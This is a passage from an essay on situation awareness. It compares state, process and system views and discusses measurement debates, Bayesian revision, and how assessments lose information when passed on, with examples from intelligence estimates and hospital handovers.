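
Endsley set out the state view in two chapters of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994) and in a 1995 article that became its standard statement. On this view, awareness is knowledge, and assessment is how people acquire it.

One reason to separate situation awareness as a state of knowledge from the process of acquiring it is that people can come to know the same thing in different ways. One pilot may see on radar that an enemy fighter has turned, while another hears it over the radio. An engineer who wants to know whether a new display helps can ask what each pilot knows, however they learned it.

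Endsley also separates awareness from the decision that follows. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they mistook for a hostile aircraft. Endsley argues that their error was in identifying the aircraft, not in deciding how to respond to a hostile one. Better rules on when to fire would not have prevented that error, but better information about the aircraft's altitude might have.

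Endsley says that people build up situation awareness over time and that it covers the recent past and near future. For example, a driver may know that the car ahead has been slowing for ten seconds, which a photograph of the road would not show. It is therefore a little unfair to describe situation awareness as a snapshot, as critics sometimes do.

Endsley also describes how people revise their awareness when events don't match their expectations. They can switch to a different model of what is going on, adjust the present one, or change goals. People often keep adjusting a wrong model long after they should have dropped it. But on this account, revising is something people do to their awareness, and it isn't obvious how much of what they need to do it is part of that awareness.

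### Awareness as a cycle

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock object to the separation in their chapter in Gilson and colleagues, and their view also appeared as an article in 1995. They start from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle. What people know directs what they do, their actions sample or change their surroundings, and what they find there alters what they know. Smith and Hancock place awareness at the core of this cycle, as the capacity to keep it going well in whatever situation arises. They define it as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness".

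On this definition, the goal has to come from outside the person, or at least from an earlier decision. Otherwise everyone's awareness would be perfect, because whatever people happened to notice would count as what they were looking for. The person must also be actively pursuing the goal, so a patrol leader who reads the model's answer and then stops looking around has no situation awareness, even while the answer remains true.

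Smith and Hancock's best evidence comes from air traffic controllers, who call their knowledge of the aircraft in their sector "the picture". Controllers sometimes lose the picture, and experienced ones often notice this as it happens. Smith and Hancock infer that awareness must include both the picture and whatever builds it and checks whether it is still good enough.

The observation is a good one, but Endsley can accept it, because knowing that your picture is out of date is itself useful knowledge. Endsley reports an experiment in which people with poor awareness didn't necessarily perform poorly, as long as they realised their awareness was poor and changed their behaviour. The controllers do show, however, that even an accurate list of facts about the aircraft leaves out something controllers rely on.

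Smith and Hancock try to describe that something with a diagram they call a risk space. It plots each pair of aircraft as a point, with the distance between them on one axis and their relative velocity on the other. In one region the aircraft can proceed, in another the controller has to step in, and in a third the pilots must take evasive action. Each point moves as the aircraft fly, so a controller who can follow it knows which pairs to watch before any action is needed. The regions stay fixed even though the aircraft change all day. Smith and Hancock claim that the diagram describes what a competent controller can do, but not that controllers have it in their heads.

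Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how pilots work with automation, were more sceptical about the term itself. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes their complaint that it had become "a ubiquitous phrase" without an accepted definition. The title of their chapter in Gilson and colleagues' book begins with the question "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Anyone who asks this would pass a test of what mode the machine is in now, but they don't know how it got there and may be just as surprised by what it does next.

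### Fitting data into a frame

Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) studied the activity directly in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*. They say sensemaking begins with some viewpoint or framework, "however minimal", which they call a frame. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Gary Klein's website, describes frames as structures that explain the data and guide the search for more. People fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data, so neither comes first. This is hard to reconcile with the Army's scheme, in which data turn into information, then knowledge, then understanding. A visitor who did not know what Thursdays in the town are like would not notice that anything was missing from the square.

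*FOCUS*, a report for the U.S. Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), divides sensemaking into six activities. Suppose the patrol leader's first frame is that today is a holiday. Seeing that the school is shut elaborates the frame. The bakery normally opens on holidays, so finding it closed gives the leader a reason to question the frame. The leader might preserve the frame by supposing that the baker is ill, compare it with the idea that the town expects an attack, or seek a new frame if neither fits. Switching to the idea of an attack is reframing. Preserving a frame isn't always a mistake, since the baker may in fact be ill.

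In their first experiment, six experienced and six novice specialists in information operations read messages based on peacekeeping in Bosnia, one at a time, and said what they thought was going on. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp caused an outbreak of cholera, which spread when refugees moved to a second camp. All twelve participants looked for connections between messages, even those the researchers had mixed in that had nothing to do with the main events. The experts generally had so much more to say that they finished only one scenario in two hours, while the novices finished two.

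Over three years, Sieck and colleagues found that experts were much more likely to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit. They also found that most people, even among the experts, had no complete mental model of a complex situation and worked with fragments, such as local causes and effects, rules of thumb and familiar patterns of cues. The groups were small, but if this is right, experts may have no single, complete picture of a situation for a test to compare with the world.

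Klein and his colleagues use "situation awareness" for the knowledge a person reaches, which is a state, and "sensemaking" for the process of reaching it, including its strategies and obstacles. Endsley regards sensemaking as the effortful part of assessment. Their disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, and is mostly about whether the state or the process deserves more study and whether data can be described before anyone has a frame for interpreting them.

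### Whose ground truth

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has a more basic objection. Calling someone's awareness accurate requires comparing it with the "ground truth", how things really were. Dekker thinks this assumes that somebody can see the situation without a particular point of view, and that the mind is a mirror that reflects the world well or badly. In practice, the person making the comparison is an experimenter with a computer log or an investigator who already knows the outcome.

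Lloyd Hitchcock, a specialist in air traffic control, illustrates the worry in Gilson and colleagues' book. Even an aircraft's altitude is ambiguous, because it can mean height above the ground or above sea level. Over a plateau, two people could give very different numbers and both be right.

Once the question specifies height above sea level, though, the aircraft either is at 9,000 feet or isn't, and a pilot who thinks it is at 4,000 may collide with something. Dekker's objection applies more strongly to the choice of questions. Somebody has to decide that altitude matters and the colour of the aircraft doesn't, and that person may know things that nobody in the cockpit could have known.

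Dekker is also concerned about how courts use the idea. He and a colleague know of an operator who went to prison after prosecutors argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness. Such an accusation is easy to make after an accident, because people can always treat the accident as proof that awareness was missing, and then use the missing awareness to explain the accident.

Distinguishing three kinds of awareness deals with part of this problem. Charles Billings, following the psychologist Richard Pew, describes them in his commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, which would take hindsight. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer would have after taking in all the information available at the time. Actual awareness is what people have. Poor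 training or a poor display may explain why actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness, but when attainable awareness itself falls short of the ideal, the operator may have done nothing wrong. Investigators who kept to this distinction would find it harder to blame people for not knowing things they could not have known.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replied that the criticisms rest on misreadings. The original account, Endsley argued, includes a feedback loop between the person and the environment and is not strictly "in the head". Wickens, in *Situation Awareness* (2015), agreed with Endsley about the fallacies and strongly endorsed the concept for practical work. Dekker was unpersuaded, and called the feedback loop 1950s cybernetics that reduced the environment to an arrow pointing at a box.

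### Awareness that belongs to a system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and other researchers in Britain think the problem comes from studying one person at a time. They see awareness as belonging to a whole system of people and tools, and emerging from how they work together. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues trace a similar idea to Artman and Garbis, who in 1998 described a team's awareness as spread over its members and the artefacts they use.

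In a patrol, the interpreter may know about the bakery, the radio operator may have heard that a road is closed, and a map in the vehicle may show where the other roads go. Nobody knows all of it, but the patrol as a whole can avoid the danger.

Endsley replies that a map isn't aware of anything, and that Stanton and his colleagues confuse awareness with its sources. Endsley also objects that if awareness only has to exist somewhere in the system, a team could count as aware while the person who has to act knows nothing. In the 1994 account, a team has good awareness to the degree that every member knows what they need to know for their own job. If two members need the same fact, both must know it.

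Dekker says this misunderstands the idea, because the claim is about the system, not its parts. He may be right about what Stanton and his colleagues meant, but Endsley's worry still matters to whoever is driving the patrol's vehicle. The systems view is more useful as a reminder that people needn't carry everything in their heads. A driver who can look at the map in time is about as well off as one who has memorised it. *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* (2015) argues that the system, state and process descriptions depend on one another, since states arise when people explore situations through systems.

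### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Those who regard awareness as a product measure how much of it a person has, as Salmon and colleagues explain, while those who regard it as a process measure how the person gets it. The best-known test of the product is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It works as follows:

1. Researchers interview experts and analyse the job to find out what an operator needs to know, at all three levels.
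2. They turn this into questions with definite answers, such as the altitude of a particular aircraft, which the pilot marks on a scale.
3. The operator works in a simulator, which the researchers freeze at a random moment, blanking every display.
4. The operator answers as many questions as time allows, in random order.
5. The researchers compare the answers with what the simulator recorded at the moment of the freeze, and score each question or level separately.

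The questions come at random times and cover a wide range, so it is hard for people to prepare for them. Endsley prefers this method to asking people to rate their own awareness, because people who don't know what they have missed may rate themselves highly.

Two experiments that Endsley describes in Gilson and colleagues' book addressed worries about the method. One examined whether pilots forgot the situation while they answered the questions. Twelve former military fighter pilots fought simulated battles of two aircraft against four, and their errors didn't grow with time, even five or six minutes after the freeze. The researchers could score only ten of the 26 questions objectively.

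In the other experiment, 25 pilots flew 90 battles with up to three stops of up to two minutes each, and 30 without stops. The stops made no significant difference to how many aircraft either side lost. After a stop, some pilots resumed in the middle of a sentence. Endsley was cautious about this result, since failing to find an effect doesn't prove there isn't one.

The first experiment also bears on what awareness contains, because the pilots still had basic facts such as altitudes and headings as well as their conclusions from them. Endsley suggests that they may have kept the inputs to their reasoning along with the outputs, or that the inputs mattered in their own right. In the market, a good set of questions would likewise include whether the bakery was open. The interpreter would know this and the patrol leader wouldn't, so SAGAT could be used to distinguish them without testing how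 either had learned anything, but only if the question writer had thought of the bakery.

Other methods suit the other views. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which researchers question operators while they work. Endsley objects that this adds to their workload and can alert them to where they should look. Eye trackers record where people look as they search for information, but not whether they understand what they see. Sarter and Woods suggested having a colleague who is working with the researchers ask operators for information, so that they reveal more of their thinking. Endsley thinks this also steers their attention.

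The systems view is the hardest to test. Salmon and colleagues reviewed 17 methods of measuring situation awareness for use with military command teams. They wanted one that could assess individuals and the team together, in several places at once and in real time, during field exercises that can't be paused. They found the existing methods inadequate and recommended combining several. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) argues that measurement will become harder, and more important, as automation and AI spread.

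### Whether the scores predict performance

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews, reports that SAGAT detected a difference researchers expected to find, for example between two displays, in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. In a meta-analysis of 243 studies, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021, Endsley gave the same 94% for SAGAT, against 64% for SPAM. These figures are impressive, but they are based on the assumption that the researchers' expectations were correct. If a new display was no better than the old one, a test that correctly found no difference would be counted as a failure.

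Endsley's meta-analysis also concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticized Endsley for including only the correlations between awareness and performance that were positive and statistically significant. Endsley justified this by arguing that not all measures of awareness are relevant to performance.

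In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to be about 0.44 or higher to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, most studies of this size would find a lower value than that, and a meta-analyst who kept only significant results would discard them. The remaining studies would all report at least 0.44, so their average would be well above 0.3. Even if the true correlation were zero, a few studies would pass by luck, and their average would still be above 0.44.

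Endsley's reason for the filter is sensible up to a point, since knowing an enemy's fuel level may have no bearing on how well a pilot lands. But researchers would have to decide which facts are relevant before seeing the correlations. If they call a measure irrelevant because it failed to predict performance, no result could count against the theory.

Other analyses suggest that awareness and performance have a real but modest relation. One pooled 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and found average effects of around medium size. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 effects from 87 studies and also found a moderate association with task performance. A medium correlation is conventionally about 0.3, at which awareness scores would account for about 9% of the variation in performance. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement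 technique for simulated air combat* (2021), Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues found a curved relation, so equal gains in a team's awareness didn't go with equal gains in performance.

Endsley's theory predicts a roughly modest relation between awareness and performance, because people who know exactly what is happening can still perform badly if they don't know the right response or have no time to carry it out. In one of Endsley's studies, awareness was related to performance only among people who had the technical and operational means to use it. Allowing for these other factors makes the theory plausible but also harder to test, because they can explain a weak correlation. Even a strong correlation wouldn't settle whether awareness is a state or a process, since people who are good at assessing situations tend to end up knowing more about them.

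### Two reports that cancel out

A small example is more help with that question. Suppose the patrol begins with no view either way, so the odds of an attack are 1:1. A shopkeeper tells the interpreter that several families left overnight, which is four times as probable if an attack is coming as if it isn't. A bus driver tells her that the stallholders are stuck behind a broken-down lorry, which is four times as probable if no attack is coming. If the reports are independent, the odds are now

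1 × 4 × ¼ = 1,

so the probability of an attack is 0.5. The interpreter passes on that number, and nothing else, to the patrol leader. A soldier who has just woken up and heard no reports would also say 0.5.

At eleven o'clock the interpreter learns that the driver made up his story and would have told it whether or not an attack was coming. His report is no longer evidence either way, so its likelihood ratio changes from ¼ to 1. The odds rise to 4:1, and the interpreter's probability rises to 0.8.

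The leader can't make this correction even after hearing that the driver lied, because the leader doesn't know which conclusion the driver's report supported or how strongly. If the two reports had favoured their conclusions by 99:1 instead of 4:1, the leader would have received the same 0.5, but the corrected probability would have been 0.99.

The leader can still learn from fresh evidence. A new, independent report that favours an attack by 3:1 would take anyone from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever that 0.5 was based on. But the leader has trouble when old evidence proves unreliable or a new report repeats an old one. If a second shopkeeper had repeated the first one's story at half past ten, the interpreter would have recognised the story and stayed at 0.5, while the leader might have counted it again and gone to 0.8.

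The interpreter, the leader and the sleepy soldier would have scored the same on a test at that time if the only question was how likely an attack was. But the interpreter was better placed to revise that estimate. Situation awareness therefore has to include both the assessment and what a person needs to revise it. Endsley can accept this, because remembering the two reports and their weight is also a state of knowledge, and a thorough set of SAGAT questions would cover them.

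The example does not support the stronger claim that people must have done the assessing themselves. Suppose the interpreter had handed the leader a card that read "Shopkeeper: families left, 4:1 for. Driver: lorry broken down, 4:1 against." The leader could have crossed out the second line and reached 0.8 as easily as the interpreter did. If the interpreter had forgotten everything except the 0.5, she would have been as unable to revise it as the leader was without the card, even though she had made the assessment herself.

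Defenders of the process view might answer that the card contains only what she thought to write down. She may also have noticed that the driver wouldn't look at her, which would have made her quicker to doubt him. People who do the work probably do remember more such details than they would write on a card. That is a good practical reason to value first-hand assessment, but the leader would be just as well off if she had written the detail down. Smith and Hancock are right that the leader's awareness will become outdated unless somebody keeps looking. The interpreter can do that, as long as she tells the leader when the driver's story stops being credible.

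## What is lost when one person interprets for another

A card listing what the shopkeeper and the bus driver said would let the patrol leader correct the assessment if one of them turned out to be lying. Few interpreters send one. Each person who relays the assessment passes on less than they know, usually for good reasons. The interpreter says that an attack is likely, the leader radios this to headquarters, and an officer there puts a red symbol on a map.

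### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). It happens when somebody draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The interpreter may have been 80% sure of the attack, but the red symbol on the map looks like any other and doesn't show how sure she was. *The Challenges of March and Simon's Organizations* (Bromiley, Koumakhov and colleagues, 2019) credits the 1958 book with bringing the study of organisations into the mainstream of writing about business.

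Someone who receives only an inference can check whether it contradicts itself or other messages. March and Simon observed that, beyond this, the recipient mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. Officers who know that this interpreter is nervous can discount everything she sends, but they can't tell whether nerves affected today's report.

Organisations accept this because nobody at the top could read all the evidence. If a hundred patrols each make fifty observations in a morning, a commander would need almost fourteen hours to spend ten seconds on each observation. People who work together also need to act on the same assumptions. If a factory's purchasing and production managers each made their own forecast of next year's sales, one might buy steel for 10,000 cars while the other hired workers for 6,000. March and Simon expected organisations to rely more on such official "facts"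 when their parts had to coordinate more, even if everyone knew they were estimates.

They also expected people to absorb more uncertainty, and to do it closer to the source, when the data are complicated and the organisation has no good vocabulary for them. An army has standard ways to report vehicles and positions, so "six trucks heading south" can pass through several headquarters almost unchanged. But it has no standard way to report a baker's habits, so the interpreter has to turn what she noticed into something that fits the report form, such as "attack likely". The details that made her judgement better than the simple detector's are therefore the least likely to be passed on.

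Absorbing uncertainty also gives people power, because others then act on premises they can't examine. March and Simon thought some people do it to gain this power. In an organisation where contradicting a colleague's factual claims is considered rude, anyone willing to make such claims confidently can influence many decisions.

### How much a summary can keep

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication, gives an exact measure of the loss. Let *θ* be the answer to a question, such as whether an attack is coming. Let *E* be the evidence and *S* a summary that somebody makes from *E*. Uncertainty about *θ* is its entropy,

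*H*(*θ*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and *p* is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, and a question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information *I*(*θ*;*E*) is the amount by which seeing the evidence reduces this uncertainty, on average:

*I*(*θ*;*E*) = *H*(*θ*) − *H*(*θ*|*E*),

where *H*(*θ*|*E*) is the average uncertainty left after seeing *E*. The rule for summaries, known as the data processing inequality, is

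*I*(*θ*;*S*) ≤ *I*(*θ*;*E*).

No summary of the evidence can contain more information about the question than the evidence does, however skilful its writer. It is also possible to say how much less it contains. Someone who has both the evidence and the summary knows no more about *θ* than someone who has only the evidence, since the summary came from it. But one can also work out what the two provide together by starting with the summary and adding whatever the evidence supplies beyond it. Both methods must give the same total, so

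*I*(*θ*;*E*) = *I*(*θ*;*S*) + *I*(*θ*;*E*|*S*).

The last term is the loss, which is how much a person who had read the summary could still learn about *θ* from the evidence. It is zero only if the summary is "sufficient" for *θ*, meaning that nobody who had read it would change their probabilities for *θ* after examining the evidence.

Suppose three lookouts watch the roads into a town. Each is right 80% of the time about whether an attack is coming, their errors are independent, and an attack is as likely as not before they report. Together, their reports provide 0.59 bits of information about whether an attack is coming, out of a possible one. The number of lookouts who expect an attack is a sufficient summary, meaning that it keeps all of this information, because the lookouts are equally reliable. Reporting only what most of them expect keeps 0.52 bits. If all three expect an attack,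 its probability is 98%, and if only two do, it is 80%. A leader who hears only that most of them expect an attack should estimate about 90%, which is too low if all three expect it and too high if two do.

Losing an eighth of the information may be acceptable for a shorter message, but the loss can be far greater when the leader asks a different question. Suppose the lookouts also wrote in their notes that the river had risen over the ford. The leader decides to avoid the main road and wants to know whether vehicles can cross at the ford. If the chances were even beforehand, the notes provide the full bit of information needed to answer. The count of lookouts who expect an attack was a perfect summary for the previous question, but it provides no information about the crossing if the river is unrelated to the attack.

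Choosing a better summary doesn't avoid this problem. A reader might ask for every detail of the evidence, and a summary can answer that only if the reader can reconstruct the evidence from it. Anyone who leaves something out is guessing what the reader will want to know later. The interpreter can guess well if she knows where the patrol is going.

The inequality holds only if *E* includes everything that went into the summary. The interpreter draws on what she knows about the town as well as on this morning's reports, so her message can contain more information than the reports do. The inequality also concerns what an ideal reader could extract, with unlimited time and every relevant skill. If the lookouts wrote their notes in a language that the leader can't read, the leader will learn far more from one sentence in English than from the notes. A summary can therefore lose information and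 still leave its reader better informed than the notes would.

### Retelling from memory

When the leader repeats the interpreter's sentence to headquarters from memory, headquarters gets a summary of a summary. The inequality applies at each step, so once one person leaves something out, nobody further along can restore it without another source.

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such chains in *Remembering* (1932). He had a person read a passage twice and write it down from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next person did the same with that version, and so on. His best-known passage was a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and a party of warriors in a canoe invites them to join a raid. One goes. In the fighting he hears that he has been hit, but he feels no pain and decides that his companions are ghosts. He returns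 home and tells people what happened, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

When Bartlett's English readers retold a story about ghosts, each working from the previous person's version, they dropped or altered whatever made no sense to them. Each change made the story more like one they might have heard before. By the tenth retelling in one chain, the ghosts were gone and the man simply died of a mortal wound. In other chains, names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed. The people doing the retelling were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

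Bartlett chose a story that would seem strange to his readers, gave them no particular reason to be accurate, and published examples rather than statistics. Soldiers passing on a warning would probably take more care. But Bartlett's readers tended to drop or alter details that didn't fit their expectations, which is worrying for anyone who assesses situations, because an anomaly is that kind of detail. A radio operator who has never heard of the bakery has no reason to think it worth repeating.

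### Handing over a patient

Hospitals are a better place to measure the loss, because nurses and doctors pass on assessments at every change of shift and often have a record to compare them with. In 2005 Pothier and colleagues ran a small simulation in which nurses handed over 12 fictional patients five times in succession. They compared three methods. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), an American handbook for nurses, gives the results:

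| Method of handover | Information retained |
|---|---|
| Speech only | 0–26% |
| Speech, with the listener taking notes | 31–58% |
| Speech, with a printed sheet about the patients | 96–100% |

With speech alone, no information survived in two of the handover cycles, and only this method introduced wrong facts. If the 31% for note-taking is what remained after the fifth handover, each nurse kept about 79% of what the previous one had passed on (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31). Someone who saw only one handover might not find that loss alarming.

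The printed sheet did well because nobody had to retell what was on it. But a sheet preserves its errors and can't include what nobody wrote down. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites another study that found errors in 67% of the sheets doctors used to hand over patients, including missing allergies and wrong medication. In an example from the agency's handbook, a nurse takes over a patient whose chart shows no pain medication on the last shift, and asks about it. Her colleague realises that she gave the patient morphine and forgot to record it. Without the question, the patient might have received a second dose too soon.

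*Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) followed 200 real handovers between nurses. Nearly half of the patients' files lacked some documentation, and 23% of cases had discrepancies in dosage. There tended to be fewer treatment errors on the next shift when the incoming nurses took an active part in the handover, for example by asking questions face to face. Wards where nurses ask more questions may also be better run in other ways, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

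A much larger study changed how doctors hand over and then counted the errors. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, worked with junior doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard method before. The doctors learned to cover five things for every patient, using the mnemonic I-PASS:

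- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans
- synthesis by the receiver

All of these except the last two, the contingency plan and the synthesis, are facts and instructions. A contingency plan tells the next doctor what to do if, say, the child's fever comes back, so it passes on part of the ability to revise the assessment. In the synthesis, the receiver repeats the main points back so that the sender can notice any errors.

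The researchers counted errors for six months before the programme and for six months after it, at the same time of year. At each hospital a nurse reviewed the records and orders, and two doctors who didn't know which period a case came from classified each suspected error. The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%, and injuries caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3, a drop of 30%. Injuries that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 and 2.8, as one would expect if the programme worked and the staff had not simply become worse at spotting injuries. A handover took 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 after it.

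These results are encouraging, but they don't show that better handovers caused the whole improvement. The hospitals had no comparison wards that carried on as before. Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, yet errors fell significantly at only six, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that may have been chance. Medication errors, the largest group, barely changed. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to none, which seems too large a drop for a change in handovers, so something else may have changed too. Starmer and colleagues introduced training, posters and feedback from senior doctors along with the mnemonic, so nobody can say which part helped most.

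Smeulers, Lucas and Vermeulen (2014) reviewed studies of nursing handovers in *Effectiveness of different nursing handover styles for ensuring continuity of information* and found no evidence that any one style led to better outcomes for patients. In Pothier's simulation, the amount of information that survived depended heavily on the handover method. It is less certain how much that information helps, partly because a nurse who misses something at the handover can often still read the chart or look at the patient.

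### A "serious possibility"

A sentence can be misunderstood even when it is passed on word for word. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official who had helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer startled the other man, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

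Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Each had had different odds in mind, from about 20 to 80 at the lowest to 80 to 20 at the highest. He found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board members had worked on the text together. It would have been useful for the State Department to know how widely the experts disagreed, but the agreed phrase concealed this.

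Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave a number to each of five expressions. He wanted writers to reserve "possible" for things they could not put odds on, and never to put an adjective such as "serious" in front of it. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark later asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what percentage they attached to various expressions.

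| Expression | Kent's figure | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 93% | 90% | 99% |
| Probable, probably | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% | 85% |
| Possible, possibly | none | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | not allowed | 60% | 49% |

The analysts agreed fairly well about "probably" but not about "serious possibility", for which most answers ranged from 25% to 95%. Wark also found that policy officials generally read the expressions as lower odds than analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 80% among officials and 90% among analysts. The survey was informal, and respondents may have compared notes, though that would have made their answers more alike.

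Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought it foolish to assign numerical odds to words. They argued that many readers would ignore the definitions anyway, which Kent admitted. He also complained that when analysts wrote that something "suggests" or "indicates" a conclusion, they almost never explained what had suggested it or how much weight it deserved. A number wouldn't fix this, since 50% can mean that there is no evidence or that a great deal of evidence cancels out, as the interpreter's two reports did.

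Sometimes the recipients are to blame. Kent describes officials who refused to accept that something was impossible to estimate and threatened to get their figures from someone less well informed. His office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office wrote the appropriate warnings, then overprinted the tables in red in case somebody separated them from the warnings. It evidently expected readers to discard any uncertainty it had left in.

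### Whether understanding can be told

Printed sheets and agreed odds help information arrive intact. Most philosophers accept that one person can pass knowledge to another by telling them. If the interpreter knows that an attack is coming, and the leader has good reason to trust her, the leader can come to know it from her. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can be passed on in the same way. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls those who deny that it can "pessimists" and their opponents "optimists".

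The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski is a pessimist about whether one person can give another understanding. She thinks a person understands by seeing for themselves how the parts of something fit together. A teacher can set up conditions in which a pupil is likely to see this, but can't hand over the understanding itself. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

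The British philosopher Alison Hills makes the case more exactly in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). Hills holds that to understand why something is so, you must be able to follow an explanation of it, give the explanation in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and supply the reasons for the conclusion. You must also be able to draw conclusions and supply reasons in similar cases, where both are a little different. In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Rather than think it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she can't explain why, and she wouldn't know what to think about a similar case, such as wearing leather shoes.

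Adding the reason may not be enough. If the friend says that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, Eleanor can repeat this and still not know what to think about eating shellfish. Hills thinks understanding the reason matters especially in ethics, where we want people to do the right thing for the right reasons and to be able to justify it to others. It seems less important for a patrol that only needs to take a different road, at least until the leader has to decide whether the warning still applies.

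John Greco points out a difficulty for some pessimists. According to an account that goes back to Aristotle, to understand something is to know its causes. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, and telling can transmit knowledge, it is hard to see why telling can't transmit understanding. Students also seem to come away from history lectures with some understanding of history, though they only listened. A pessimist can reply that the students did a lot of thinking while they listened, or that knowing a cause falls short of understanding, as it did for Pritchard's boy.

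In *Testifying Understanding* (2015), Kenneth Boyd argues that, whatever understanding turns out to be, people can acquire "easy" understanding by being told. Suppose you know a little about baseball and see a pitcher deliberately throw four bad balls, which lets the batter walk to first base. You ask a friend who knows the game why anyone would do that. She explains that this batter is very good, the next one is poor, and the team in the field needs only one more out. Boyd treats this as a case where someone comes to understand a play from a short explanation. You could probably also say what the pitcher would have done if the next batter had been the better one.

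Whether information is easy depends on the listener. An anaesthetist who hears that a patient's blood pressure collapsed just after an antibiotic will suspect a severe allergic reaction, and will know what else to look for and what would rule it out. A visitor who hears the same sentence learns only that one event followed the other. Boyd's view allows for this, since information that is complicated for most people may still be easy for an expert.

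In *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, Malfatti and Findl reject the standard view that a speaker can only make understanding easier to achieve. They argue that a speaker can transmit understanding, but under considerably different conditions from those for transmitting knowledge. An optimist can add that knowledge isn't always easy to transmit either, because anyone who learns from another person has to contribute something. A six-year-old who is told that a certain equation has no rational solutions won't come to know it in any useful sense, because the child doesn't know what a rational solution is.

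The pessimists seem right that accepting someone's conclusion on trust doesn't give us the ability to reach such conclusions ourselves. The leader can share the interpreter's belief just by trusting her, but that doesn't make the leader any better at working out what an empty square would mean in the next town. The optimists are right that people often have the ability already and lack only a fact. The patrol leader knows how shops work. If the interpreter adds one sentence, explaining that the bakery opens even on holidays and is shut today, the leader gains a good part of her understanding and can see why this isn't a holiday and what it would mean if the baker turned out to be ill.

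Other parts would take much longer. Suppose she also noticed that the shopkeeper sounded frightened when he said good morning. She can report this, and the leader can use it today, but the leader still won't be able to hear fear in the next shopkeeper's voice. To learn that, the leader would have to spend months in the town with somebody who could point it out. Conclusions are easy to pass on because the recipient needs so little to take them in. To use one well when circumstances change, the recipient also needs some of the evidence, a chance to ask about it, and enough shared background with the sender to know what to ask.

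A person may not need to know or understand something to help others do so. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution teaches it accurately from good sources, and her pupils come to know things that she doesn't. Something similar can happen with understanding. Suppose a radio operator doesn't understand the interpreter's note about the bakery but reads it out to an officer at headquarters. If the officer once lived in the town, he will understand at once why the square is empty. A language model might therefore help its readers to understand a situation even if Searle is right that it understands nothing. But if the officer asks whether the bakery's shutters were down or the owner had only locked the door, the operator can't tell him, and somebody will have to ask the interpreter.

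## What happens to people who let a machine interpret for them

A patrol leader who receives the interpreter's evidence along with her conclusion may still not use the evidence. People who let a machine interpret for them often have the same facts as before but take in less of what those facts mean. After months, they may also become worse at interpreting for themselves. The leader could regain awareness by spending ten minutes with the notes, but would need practice to regain a lost skill.

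### The stages a machine can take over

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. At the market, a camera could count the people in the square, a program could work out that an attack is likely and recommend another road, and a self-driving vehicle could take that road. Designers can choose separately how far to automate each stage.

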